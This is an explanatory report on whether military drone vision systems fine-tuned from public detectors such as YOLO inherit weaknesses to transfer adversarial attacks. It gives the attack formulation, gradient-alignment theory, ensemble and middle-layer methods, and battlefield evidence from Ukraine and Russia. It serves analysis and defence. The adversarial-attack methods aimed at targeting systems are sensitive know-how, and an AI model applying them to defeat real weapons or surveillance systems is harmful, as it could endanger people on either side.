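# Do military vision systems built on public models inherit weaknesses that an adversary can exploit?

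## What are backbones, open detectors and transfer attacks?

A military vision system is a program that finds and labels objects such as vehicles, aircraft or people in images from a camera or another sensor. The program is usually a neural network, and its developer seldom has to start from scratch, because companies and universities publish trained networks that anyone can download. An adversary can also download these networks, work out which changes to an image make them fail, and try the same changes on a military system it has never obtained.

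Suppose an army wants a small drone that spots trucks. Its engineers download a detector, train it further on a few thousand of their own aerial photographs, and load the result onto the drone. The opponent has neither the drone nor the photographs, but it has the same downloaded detector. It computes a pattern that makes that detector miss a truck, paints the pattern on its trucks, and hopes the drone will miss them too. The chance that this works depends on how much of the original detector remains after the army's training, and on whether the pattern exploits the part that remains.

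### From download to drone

A neural network turns an image into an answer through a long series of simple calculations. Its weights are the numbers in those calculations, and training adjusts them. The backbone, the large first part of the network, turns the image into features, which are numerical descriptions of edges and textures in the early layers and of wheels or whole vehicles in later ones. In a detector, a smaller part called the head turns the features into a list of boxes, each with a class name and a confidence score. Many detectors also have a "neck" between the backbone and the head that merges features from several scales.

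Training usually happens in two stages. In pretraining, a developer trains the network on a large general dataset. The classic choice is ImageNet, which in its usual version has photographs in 1,000 classes. For detectors, the usual choice is COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with boxes around objects of 80 classes. In fine-tuning, the user continues the training on images of the real task. Ultralytics' *How to Fine-Tune YOLO on a Custom Dataset*, a guide from the company behind a widely used line of open detectors, explains which weights carry over between the two stages. The backbone and neck transfer whole. Only the last layer of each classification branch depends on the number of classes, so only that layer has to start from new weights. When a user takes the smallest current model from COCO's 80 classes to 5 new ones, 696 of its 708 weight tensors (blocks of numbers) transfer.

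That count applies only at the start of fine-tuning, which then changes the weights by an amount the user can control. A user can freeze the backbone, which keeps its public weights throughout fine-tuning. Ultralytics recommends freezing most of the backbone when the new dataset is small and resembles COCO, and letting every layer change when the images are far from COCO. For "fundamentally different" material, such as satellite and radar images, it suggests training from scratch, which keeps the public design but none of the public weights. So a military system can use a well-known open detector and inherit little from the downloaded weights.

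Most users take the weights, mainly because training from scratch requires far more data and computing. According to Ultralytics' *Train Your First Model*, training from scratch takes days of computing and huge datasets, while fine-tuning on about a hundred images takes about a minute on a laptop. Those are a vendor's figures for a beginner's exercise with pictures of pills, but the gap is real. Ultralytics' *YOLO26 Training Recipe* reports that every base model in the company's current family was first trained for 150 passes over Objects365, which has 1.74 million labelled training images by Ultralytics' count, and then trained on COCO. An army with a few thousand hand-labelled photographs of a rare vehicle cannot match that. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, call public backbones "the most common and efficient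 solution for researchers and engineers alike".

The drone's computer is also small and runs off a battery, and the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family of detectors serves this market. Older two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions of the image that might hold an object, then classify each region. The first YOLO, which Redmon and colleagues introduced in 2016, was much faster because it predicted all boxes and classes in a single pass. Ultralytics released YOLO26 in January 2026 in five sizes, all free to download. By the company's count, the smallest has 2.4 million weights and the largest has 55.7 million. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, call YOLO the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry, though they are describing their own product.

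YOLO is a family of detectors with different designs. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) lists versions from several unrelated groups, with different backbones and different ways of producing boxes. YOLOv12 relies on attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of an image to one another, while most other versions use plain convolutions. Even within one generation, small and large models can have different kinds of design, as in YOLO27, which Ultralytics has announced but not released. An opponent who learns only that a drone "runs YOLO" therefore doesn't know which design it uses.

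### The attacker's calculation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change across an entire image, computed to make a model err. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern with the same purpose that covers only one area, such as a printed sheet on the roof of a truck. The painted truck in the example carries a patch. To use a perturbation instead, the opponent would have to alter the drone's images after the camera takes them.

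The calculation behind both is training turned round. In training, a developer asks which change to the weights would lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. An attacker leaves the weights alone and asks which change to the pixels would raise it. Let S be the surrogate (the model that the attacker holds), T the target (the model on the drone), x the image, y the correct answer, δ the change and L the loss. The attacker's problem is then:

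**find the δ that maximises L(S(x + δ), y), with |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel; then give x + δ to T.**

The limit ε keeps the change δ small. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, ε might be 8, which people hardly notice. For a patch, the limit applies to the location of the change instead of its strength, so δ can take any value inside the patch and is zero outside it. The attacker finds δ with the gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes two standard methods in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The fast gradient sign method takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the change back within the limit.

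T does not appear in the maximisation. The attacker needs the target only at the end, so they can do the whole calculation in an office far from any drone.

An attacker who has the target model itself can defeat it easily, at least when altering digital images. *NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a perturbation attack that shifts and shrinks a detector's boxes and pushes its class scores towards "background". On COCO images, the attack cut the accuracy of a YOLO detector from 53.3 to 0.6 out of 100, and that of Faster R-CNN from 51.0 to 0.4. Whatever protection the drone has comes from the difference between S and T.

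### What the opponent knows

Researchers classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the target. In a white-box attack, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, the attacker has full knowledge of the target. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows nothing about the target's internals. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between. NIST's examples include an attacker who knows the model's design but not its weights, and one who knows the weights but not the training data.

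An attacker who knows a model's backbone but not its fine-tuning is in a grey-box setting, and Arakelyan and colleagues treat this as the defining case. They describe a model by its final training dataset, its final weights, its pretrained backbone, and how it was tuned (which layers the developer retrained, and how deep the new classifier on top is). Their grey-box attacker knows at least the backbone, with its public weights, and may or may not know the rest. The drone's opponent knows only that minimum, if it has guessed correctly which public model the developer downloaded. If it has guessed wrong, it is carrying out a black-box attack without knowing it. How much an adversary can find out about the components of fielded systems is an empirical question.

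In much of the literature, a black-box attacker may still send images to the target and see its outputs. With enough outputs, the attacker can estimate the gradient or find an image that the model gets wrong by trial and error. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, while Arakelyan and colleagues give a range of 1,000 to 100,000 for the field. An opponent cannot send a thousand test images to an enemy's drone. Without queries, it has to use a transfer attack, which is computed on S and used on T.

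MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, keeps a catalogue of attack techniques called ATLAS, which covers the opponent's plan almost step by step. *Use Pre-Trained Model* covers choosing an off-the-shelf model as the surrogate, and *Black-Box Transfer* covers the white-box attack on that surrogate and its use on the target. MITRE reasons that if the surrogate is "close enough" to the target, the attack will likely work on both. That is reasonable, but the whole dispute is over how close is close enough, which depends on why attacks transfer. Arakelyan and colleagues also cite a finding by Katzir and Elovici (2021) that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial image will fool a model the attacker has not seen. This is a problem for an opponent with one convoy to hide, who needs that prediction more than a good average success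 rate.

### Counting successes

The transfer success rate is the share of attacked images that the target model gets wrong when the attack was made on a surrogate model. If an attacker alters 1,000 images, and the surrogate gets 900 wrong and the target 400, the transfer success rate is 40%. Arakelyan and colleagues count any answer that differs from the true label as an error, even on images that the target would have got wrong without the attack. If the target gets 100 of the 1,000 original images wrong, the attack accounts for only about 300 of the 400 errors. A transfer success rate reported without the error rate on clean images therefore makes the attack look more effective than it is.

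The usual score for detectors is mean average precision (mAP). A box counts as right if it has the right class and overlaps the true box by enough, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a test set has four trucks, and the detector draws five boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The first two boxes each find a truck, so precision (the share of boxes that are right) is 100% at both points. Finding the third truck takes four boxes, of which three are right, so precision there is 75%. The detector never finds the fourth truck, which counts as 0. The average of 100, 100, 75 and 0 is about 69, and this is the average precision for trucks. If the average precision for people is 51, mAP over the two classes is 60. COCO's version repeats this calculation at ten overlap thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95,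 and averages the results. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) points out that papers differ in the details.

Most studies of attacks on detectors report a fall in mAP, and it is tempting to read a fall as hidden objects. The two can come apart badly:

- A detector has 20 classes, each with an average precision of 60. An attack makes every tank disappear and leaves the other classes alone. mAP drops from 60 to 57. *BadDet* (2022), which concerns sabotage during training, notes the same effect: the loss of one class among many hardly moves the overall score.
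- An attack nudges every box so that its overlap with the true box goes from 0.92 to 0.62. Each box used to pass nine of COCO's ten thresholds and now passes three, so a detector without other faults falls from 90 to 30. The operator still has a box on every vehicle.
- An attack lowers all confidence scores in the same proportion. mAP depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not change. But a detector in use normally shows only boxes above a fixed confidence, and the screen may go blank.

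False boxes also lower mAP, though they may be a nuisance to the operator without hiding anything. *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) therefore counts "hiding" and "creating" effects separately. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (2020) measures what share of the objects found in the clean images are no longer covered by any box after the attack, which suits the drone better. For trials with a single real object, *Attack Anything* (2024) replaces mAP with how often the detector finds the object.

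The word "success" can also mislead, because it doesn't always refer to the same measure. *Fast Local Attack* (2020) defines "attack success ratio" as the relative fall in mAP, so an attack that lowers a detector's mAP from 50 to 30 has a ratio of 40%. In the earlier example, 40% meant 400 wrong answers in 1,000.

### Shared design, shared weights, shared data

Two models described as "both built on YOLO26" may share a design, meaning the same layers in the same order. They may share weights, meaning that both started from the same file of trained numbers. Or they may share training data, such as COCO, whatever their designs. MITRE's *Train Proxy via Gathered AI Artifacts* makes the same distinction, listing data, model architectures and pre-trained models as things an adversary can use to make a surrogate.

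Suppose the army started from the second-smallest YOLO26 file, with its pretraining on Objects365 and COCO. The opponent could choose among these surrogates:

| The opponent's surrogate | Same design | Same starting weights | Same pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The very file that the army downloaded | yes | yes | yes |
| The largest YOLO26 | in part | no | yes |
| A different detector, trained on COCO | no | no | in part |
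| The army's design, trained from random weights on other images | yes | no | no |

The models of different sizes in the second row come from one release and share a basic architecture and training images, but they share no trained weights because Ultralytics trained each size separately from scratch. None of the four surrogates was trained on the army's own photographs, which the opponent does not have.

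Models that share weights also share a design, because the weights fit only that design, and they share the effects of the pretraining data. If a researcher develops an attack on a public model and it also works on a fine-tuned copy, the researcher can't tell from that result alone whether the shared weights were responsible, or whether the attack could have been developed just as well on another model with the same design or the same training pictures. If the weights are responsible, the army can retrain from scratch, though this is expensive. If the weakness comes from the pictures, or from something all such networks have in common, retraining on the same public data would help very little.

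## How much military vision is built from public parts, and can an adversary tell?

An adversary who wants a good surrogate has to find out the target's lineage, meaning the public design, weights and data its developer built it from. Journalists, researchers and intelligence agencies have published much about the parts inside military drones, but most of it covers parts that would not help an adversary choose a surrogate.

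### Which parts matter

People who say that a weapon uses "commercial" or "open-source" AI may be talking about any of six layers:

| Layer | Example | Help in choosing a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Computer board | Nvidia Jetson Orin | Very little: it only limits how large the network can be |
| Software framework | TensorFlow | Very little: it can run almost any network |
| Network design | The smallest YOLO26 | The opponent can train its own copy |
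| Pretrained weights | The COCO weights for that design | The opponent can start from the same backbone |
| Training data | COCO, or photographs from the front | The opponent can train on the same images, if it can get them |
| Finished vendor model | The detector inside a drone on sale | The opponent may be able to buy the product |

An attack exploits the calculation a network performs, which depends on the network's design and on the weights it learned from its training data. The board and the software framework only run that calculation, so a trained detector gives nearly the same answers on an engineer's laptop as on a drone. Finding out how much an attacker gains from knowing the design, the weights or the data requires experiments.

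The board gets most of the attention because it often survives a crash and carries its maker's name, but two systems with the same board don't necessarily run the same network. Investigators keep finding the Jetson Orin, a small computer from the US chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Jetson computers also have civilian uses, and the Indian newspaper Mint notes that a Japanese manufacturer trained one to spot defects in gearboxes. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, reports that the German company Quantum Systems puts a Jetson Orin in its Vector reconnaissance drone. Ukraine has more than 500 Vectors. Russia's V2U attack drone also has a Jetson Orin.

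Boards can also differ within one family of drones. Militarnyi's *Molniya on Windows 11* reports that the attack version of Russia's Molniya has been found with a Jetson Orin, while the reconnaissance version has a Raspberry Pi 5 and a Chinese mini PC.

Frameworks are hardly more informative. Google confirmed in 2018 that it was supplying TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to Project Maven, the US Defense Department's programme for finding objects in drone video. TensorFlow can run a Faster R-CNN, a YOLO or a network that nobody outside the programme has seen, so its use doesn't identify the model. The same is true of the "NVIDIA software" that the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* lists in another Russian attack drone.

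### What Ukrainian developers reuse

The CSIS study provides the best evidence on the layers that matter. Kateryna Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian military officials and Ukrainian and US manufacturers for it. She found that Ukrainian engineers increasingly use open-source software and "existing computer vision models" to work faster and keep costs down. This makes most sense for expendable drones, because a custom network is seldom worth building for a drone that flies once.

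Bondar was more specific in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones*. She said that most of the algorithms that steer Ukrainian drones on their final approach derive from free open-source models, which developers then retrain intensively on classified battle data. "Retrain" suggests that the developers start from the public weights, in which case these drones closely resemble the truck-spotter in the earlier example. She does not name any of the models. The study also mentions open-source "frameworks" and "models" close together, so some developers may reuse only the framework.

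This claim has less independent support than it seems to. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) also reports that Ukraine's AI comes from the commercial sector, open source and available technologies, but it credits an expert at CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center, where Bondar works. All three accounts may go back to the same interviews. Still, a manufacturer looking for contracts has little reason to exaggerate how much it borrowed.

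Public weights are also likely to appeal to Ukrainian companies. CSIS reports that these companies train small models on small datasets so that the models run on cheap chips and engineers can update them quickly. A developer with few images gains the most from someone else's pretraining. The link to public weights is an inference, because the study does not discuss where the developers' weights come from.

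The last stage of training is private. Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry, built what it calls a "universal military data set", with fixed rules for labelling. Approved companies can ask for the footage that best matches their drone's altitude, camera and resolution, then train on it inside the ministry's protected system. According to Breaking Defense, developers often tailor a model to one type of drone or one sector of the front. Russia therefore faces many small Ukrainian models with different final training. If most of them started from the same few public files, one attack might still work on several.

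ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, makes a module the size of a bar of soap that adds target detection to almost any strike drone. It contains a camera, a small computer and a model that recognises infantry, cars, trucks, artillery, air defence systems and tanks. CSIS reports that ZIR trained the model on "open-source data". Elsewhere the study uses that phrase for material from social media, so the images may be public without being a research dataset that anyone can download. A Russian team could collect similar pictures, but probably not the same ones. ZIR also uses ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot program, but this has no bearing on this kind of attack because ArduPilot flies the aircraft and does not recognise anything.

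According to the CSIS study, ZIR's module locks on to targets from 1 km away. But another Ukrainian developer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Manufacturers' descriptions of their own systems should be read with some caution.

The US company Skydio began in 2014 with simple tracking software for consumer drones, which customers used to film athletes. It later adapted the software for military use, and its engineers now refine deep-learning detectors for both ordinary and infrared cameras. The company has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine. Its current X10D mainly serves businesses and public safety agencies, so an opponent might be able to buy a related civilian drone. CSIS does not report whether the civilian and military drones run the same network, or whether Skydio ever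 started from public weights.

Many "AI drones" also do not choose their own targets. In October 2026 NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* described a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, an attack drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. Its onboard network learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects. But the pilot selected the target, an old car on a dirt road, and the drone only followed it over the last stretch of the flight. A pattern that makes a detector miss a truck may be useless once a person has selected the truck. The attacker would have to disrupt the tracking instead, which can use a different algorithm. In the CSIS study, The Fourth Law describes one algorithm that tracks the target, another that flies the drone and a separate neural network that refines the target's outline.

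These drones were also rare when Bondar did her research. Ukraine contracted nearly 2 million drones in 2024, and only 10,000 of them, about half of one percent, definitely had AI guidance. She told Breaking Defense that the real number might be much higher and that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025.

### What investigators recovered from Russian drones

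Ukraine has examined several Russian weapons that can reportedly find targets without a pilot, starting with the V2U. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) relays a parts list from Ukraine's Defence Intelligence that includes a Chinese Leetop A203 minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin, a Sony image sensor, a rangefinder and a solid-state drive. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* gives the Leetop model as the A603 instead. The agency said that the V2U can search for and select targets by itself, but the published description does not cover the network that picks them. The agency also assumed that the drone navigates by comparing what its camera sees with stored photographs of the terrain. That comparison is a separate task from recognising a truck and may not use a detector.

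In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a new version of the Shahed-136, a long-range attack drone, and found a Jetson Orin computing module and an infrared camera inside. Khrystoforov (2025), in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*, writes that the module can compare images with "downloaded models". "Downloaded" probably means only that someone had loaded the models onto the drone, so it doesn't show that they came from a public source.

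Defence Intelligence was more careful about another Jetson Orin, which it found in Russia's S-71 Monochrome cruise missile. In a statement reported in Censor.NET's *DIU has detected Nvidia Jetson in Russian "Monochrom" missile*, the agency said the find "may indicate" AI, and the board alone does not support a stronger claim.

Investigators learned much more from the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia produces in large numbers. On 6 July 2026, one killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times investigated the attack in August, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its evidence. The drones had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for contacting an operator. Ukrainian specialists believe the operators sent the drone towards the petrol station and left it to pick the exact target, such as a propane tank.

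The computer's contents were not encrypted, so the investigators could view the terrain images it used for navigation and read code that showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack. Tom's Hardware reports that the same was true of modules from intact test drones.

A list of target types is useful to an adversary even though it does not identify the network. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to throw off image recognition. They needed to know only that the drones look for these tanks, and could do this without a surrogate model or gradients. Tom's Hardware gives no evidence on whether the sheeting works.

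The investigators may also have had the whole network. A drone without a radio link has to carry its detector on board, so the weights must have been on that computer. If the storage survived and the weights were as unprotected as the code, Ukraine could have copied them. Neither Meduza nor Tom's Hardware reports that anyone did so or identified the design, but an intelligence agency that had done either would have good reason to keep it secret.

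### What a captured model would reveal

An investigator with a readable weights file could probably tell which public model it came from. The number and shapes of the weight blocks depend on the network's design, and fine-tuning changes almost none of those shapes. If the developer froze the backbone, its weights would match the public file exactly. Even if the developer trained every layer, a short fine-tuning would probably leave many weights close to their public values. Engineers often convert a network to a compressed format to run it on a small computer, which would make the comparison harder.

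If the opponent had the weights, it could run a white-box attack on its own copy of that version of the model and would no longer need to rely on transfer from another model. A painted pattern would still have to work from a distance and on a moving vehicle.

The advantage might not last. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers retrain their models frequently because Russia keeps changing its decoys and camouflage. Russian developers seem to update theirs too. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, on a Molniya with a combination of camera and computer that had previously appeared only on the V2U. He wrote that "the enemy is using the V2U platform to train its neural network". If he is right, data from one type of drone may be used to train the models in another.

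If the developer replaced the captured model with a retrained successor, the opponent would again need attacks that transfer from one model to another. But the captured model should be a much better surrogate than a public download, because it already includes the developer's private training. This advantage depends on the successor being trained from the captured version, and most of it would be lost if the developer started again from a different public model.

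Encryption is supposed to prevent all this. CSIS reports that an adversary can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encrypted software slows the adversary down considerably. Bondar told Breaking Defense that Ukrainian models leave the government's training system only in encrypted form. The Molniya modules were unencrypted, but they came from trials that Russia began in May 2026. A production version could have better protection, so this difference between the two armies may not last. The claims about Ukrainian encryption come from the Ukrainian side, and no outsider has published a test of it.

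Encryption is also limited because a drone has to decrypt its network to run it. A laboratory with a captured computer may therefore be able to recover the key or read the weights from memory. CSIS claims only that encryption slows the adversary.

A captured drone that still works could be useful to an opponent who cannot read its files. On a workbench, the opponent could show the camera one picture after another and watch the response, making many more queries than would be possible against a drone in flight. A lock on the targeting function can block this. VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian targeting systems, needs a PIN before each mission, and CSIS reports that an enemy who captures the drone without the code cannot use its targeting.

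### Papers, licences and theft

An opponent can also learn about a system's lineage without capturing anything. Academic papers disclose the most. In *Towards Trustworthy Defense AI*, Al-Omari, Alyousef and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for military vehicles, aircraft and soldiers that they built at Prince Sultan University in Riyadh. They started with YOLOv8l, the second-largest model in an earlier Ultralytics generation, and its COCO weights. They left the design unchanged and fine-tuned the model for 100 passes over a public dataset of 26,315 labelled images in 12 classes. They also published many of their training settings. With these details, a reader could train a near copy of the detector without seeing the original.

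The system is a university prototype, however. It processed 35 images per second on a powerful workstation graphics card, not on a drone's computer, and the paper does not report that any army uses it. The prototype shows that an open detector and its public weights are a natural starting point for a developer with a military task. A defence contractor could start from the same weights without publishing anything about it.

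Tenders and licences could offer smaller clues. A tender might name a board or framework that every bid must support, and a product's licence notices might list its open-source components. But some open-source licences require a seller to share its code, but only with customers who receive the product, and a company can often remove that duty by paying for a private licence, such as the one Ultralytics sells.

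A state that breaks into a supplier may learn far more about a detector than it could from news reports. CyberScoop describes a case from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026), which lists misuse of the company's AI models. A hacking group copied mailboxes at makers of drone components, stole the complete software development kit of a drone vision system, and then spent days recovering the system's architecture. The group appears to be Midnight Blizzard, which the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) connects that name with the same self-rewriting malware that CyberScoop describes.

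### What the public record cannot establish

CSIS, Breaking Defense and NPR describe Ukrainian drones in some detail, and Meduza and Tom's Hardware do the same for the Molniya, but none of the five names the detector or the weights in a fielded system. The claim that armies build on public models therefore rests on interviews, prototypes and the economics of small datasets. It is very plausible for cheap drones, but nobody can put a percentage on it. Bondar's strongest word, "most", applies to one function of one country's drones in early 2025.

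The evidence also comes overwhelmingly from one war, in which both sides lose thousands of drones where the enemy can pick them up. We can learn little from it about Chinese systems, or about large Western programmes that own huge image archives and could afford to train a network from scratch.

The public record also doesn't show how much each side knows about the other's vision models. Ukraine may have the Molniya's weights, and Russia may have broken the encryption on a Ukrainian module, without either having announced it. An opponent who knows nothing about a system can still guess which public model it was built on, because only a few open detectors are popular. A correct guess helps only if an attack on the public model also works on the private model built from it.

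## Why does an attack made on one network fool another?

An attacker needs only the gradients of the two networks and a short calculation to estimate how much a change computed on the surrogate will raise the target's loss. The gradient at an image has one number for each pixel, which measures how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The surrogate's gradient is g_S, and the target's is g_T.

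If the attacker makes a small change δ, the target's loss rises by about δ · g_T. To get this figure, multiply each pixel's change by the target's sensitivity to that pixel, then add up the products. The best direction to move in would be g_T, but the attacker has only g_S, so they take a step of total length e along g_S. Putting that step into the sum gives:

**rise in T's loss ≈ e × |g_T| × cos θ**

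Here |g_T| is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. For a white-box attacker, θ is zero and cos θ is 1, so cos θ is the share of the white-box gain that a transferred attack achieves. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived and tested this result in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*

If an image has only two pixels and the target's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, a white-box attacker can raise the target's loss by 5e. A surrogate with the gradient (4, 3) points the attacker in the direction (0.8, 0.6), which raises the loss by (0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4)e = 4.8e, almost as much. A surrogate with the gradient (4, −3) points the attacker at a right angle to the target's gradient, so the gain is (0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4)e = 0, however badly the surrogate itself fails.

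If the attacker can instead change each pixel by at most ε, as in the earlier drone example, they use only the sign of each number in the gradient. The surrogate with (4, 3) then gives the full white-box gain of 7ε, because both its signs match the target's. The surrogate with (4, −3) gives 3ε − 4ε = −ε, so the target's loss falls slightly.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large are almost exactly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.003. If networks had nothing in common, attacks would hardly ever transfer. But an attack can transfer with a cosine well below 1. If a white-box attack would raise the target's loss by ten times what an error requires, a cosine of 0.1 is enough.

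The formula treats the loss as linear. This approximation has some support, since early explanations of adversarial examples rested on how close deep networks are to linear functions, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. But it becomes less accurate as the step gets longer, and most modern attacks take many steps.

Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on images of handwritten eights and nines, and on Android malware. They trained several kinds of classifier, from linear models to small neural networks, each in a simple and a complex version. For the digits, they trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images. The more closely a surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer the transfer attack came to doing as much damage as a white-box attack. Simple surrogates also transferred better on average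 than complex ones, even with a fifth of the training data. A complex model's loss has many small local peaks, and the target's loss may not have a peak where the attacker finds one.

The formula also explains an earlier finding, mentioned in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021), that success rates change when the surrogate and the target swap roles. Similarity alone can't explain the change, because the cosine is the same in both directions. But the length of the target's gradient differs, and targets with longer gradients are easier to fool.

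### Why the gradients line up

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) offers an explanation for why two networks that started from different random weights should have related gradients. Images contain faint patterns that help to predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. The paper calls these patterns non-robust features. People don't notice them, but a network in training uses any pattern that lowers its loss.

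In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures so slightly that a person saw no difference, but a trained network classified them differently. If the network now classified a picture of a dog as a cat, they labelled it "cat". They built a training set this way and trained a new network on nothing else. The new network recognised ordinary, unaltered cats far better than chance, although most of the "cats" it had learned from looked like other things to a person. The alterations must have carried real information about cats. That would explain why an attack made on one network fools another, because networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn the same patterns.

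Two years earlier, in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr and colleagues had found that a given image can be changed in many independent directions that lead to an error, about 25 for a small network on handwritten digits. Two networks shared a good part of these directions. The more directions each network has, the more likely they are to share some. Tramèr and colleagues also constructed a task on which attacks do not transfer between accurate models, so transfer depends on the data and is not guaranteed.

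These accounts are compatible. Shared features would cause the directions to overlap, and the cosine is a way to measure that overlap. For the army with the truck-spotting drone, shared features are the most worrying explanation, because retraining from scratch on the same public photographs would probably not remove them. None of these experiments tested how much more it helps an attacker if the two networks also share weights.

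### Better ways to use a surrogate

A surrogate's gradient has a part it shares with other networks and a part peculiar to itself. An attacker wants only the shared part, and one way to get it is to attack several surrogates at once, so that their peculiar parts cancel. In the earlier example, the target's gradient is (3, 4). Surrogates with gradients (7, 1) and (−1, 7) each have a cosine of 0.71 with it, and each alone gives a gain of about 3.5e. Their average is (3, 4), which matches the target's gradient and gives the full 5e. Real ensembles never cancel this neatly, because surrogates that resemble one another share some of their peculiarities.

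Another way to make an attack transfer is to target the network's middle layers. These respond to textures and parts that many networks pick out, while the last layers depend heavily on the particular classes and training run. The attacker looks for a change that distorts the surrogate's features in a middle layer as much as possible, instead of one that raises the final loss. Such an attack can work without the target's list of classes, which is useful against an army that has replaced the last layer with its own.

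Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran more than 100 transfer attacks through the same test. Most used ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, as the surrogate. The targets included VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and ViT, a vision transformer, which relies on attention. Each attack could change every pixel by up to 16 on a 0-to-255 scale, twice the limit in the earlier example. The table gives the share of 1,000 attacked images that each network misclassified.

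| Attack | ResNet-50 (the surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| The same on four surrogates | 99.4% | 100% (also a surrogate) | 32.2% |
| Best ViT result for a middle-layer attack | 98.4% | 94.1% | 52.7% |
| Best ViT result from ResNet-50 alone | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

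Going from one step to ten made the attack almost perfect against the surrogate, ResNet-50, but worse against everything else, because the extra steps exploited quirks of the surrogate. Adding momentum, which averages the direction over successive steps, more than made up for that loss on both VGG-16 and ViT. Adding three more convolutional surrogates then more than doubled the success rate on ViT. This gain came from the differences between the networks. Wang and colleagues found that ensembles made of slightly altered copies of one network tended to do worse. Across all the networks and defences in the test, plain averaging did better than three of the four schemes they cite for weighting the surrogates, so their results give little support to their recommendation of such schemes.

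Results for middle-layer attacks varied widely. One well-known version, which weights each feature by its importance to the surrogate's answer, raised the rate on VGG-16 from 57.9% to 71.2% but lowered it on ViT from 14.5% to 12.6%. Perhaps the features it weighted most heavily were common to convolutional networks but had little effect on a transformer's output. The version in the table is designed to suppress features that only the surrogate uses.

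The method in the last row, which combines many random transformations of the surrogate, raised the success rate from 7.5% to 90.6% with the same surrogate, target and limit on the change. So two networks don't have a fixed transfer rate between them, and a low figure in an old paper may only mean that the attack was poor. Reported improvements can also be unreliable. Wang and colleagues found that several newer attacks failed to beat an established one from the same category, and that some papers had compared a new method only with weaker kinds of attack.

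Other recent papers disagree about whether published figures understate or overstate how well attacks transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) argues that benchmarks have greatly underestimated transfer attacks by using only undefended surrogates. When the attacker could also choose a defended surrogate, the expected loss of accuracy rose by 12.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and by a modest 4.2 points on ImageNet, making it 3.73 and 2.15 times as high respectively. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that questionable assumptions in existing studies can make transfer look stronger than it is. Its own protocol allows the attacker one surrogate and no feedback from the target, which is close to the position of an opponent who has never handled the drone.

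All these tests concern classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and changes that the attacker makes directly to the digital file.

### RAND's test of what knowledge is worth

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the Defense Department, breaks down an attacker's success by what the attacker knows. This can help an army decide which secrets to guard. The experiment, published by the US research organisation RAND Corporation, is now old and used a small network, but few others address the question so directly.

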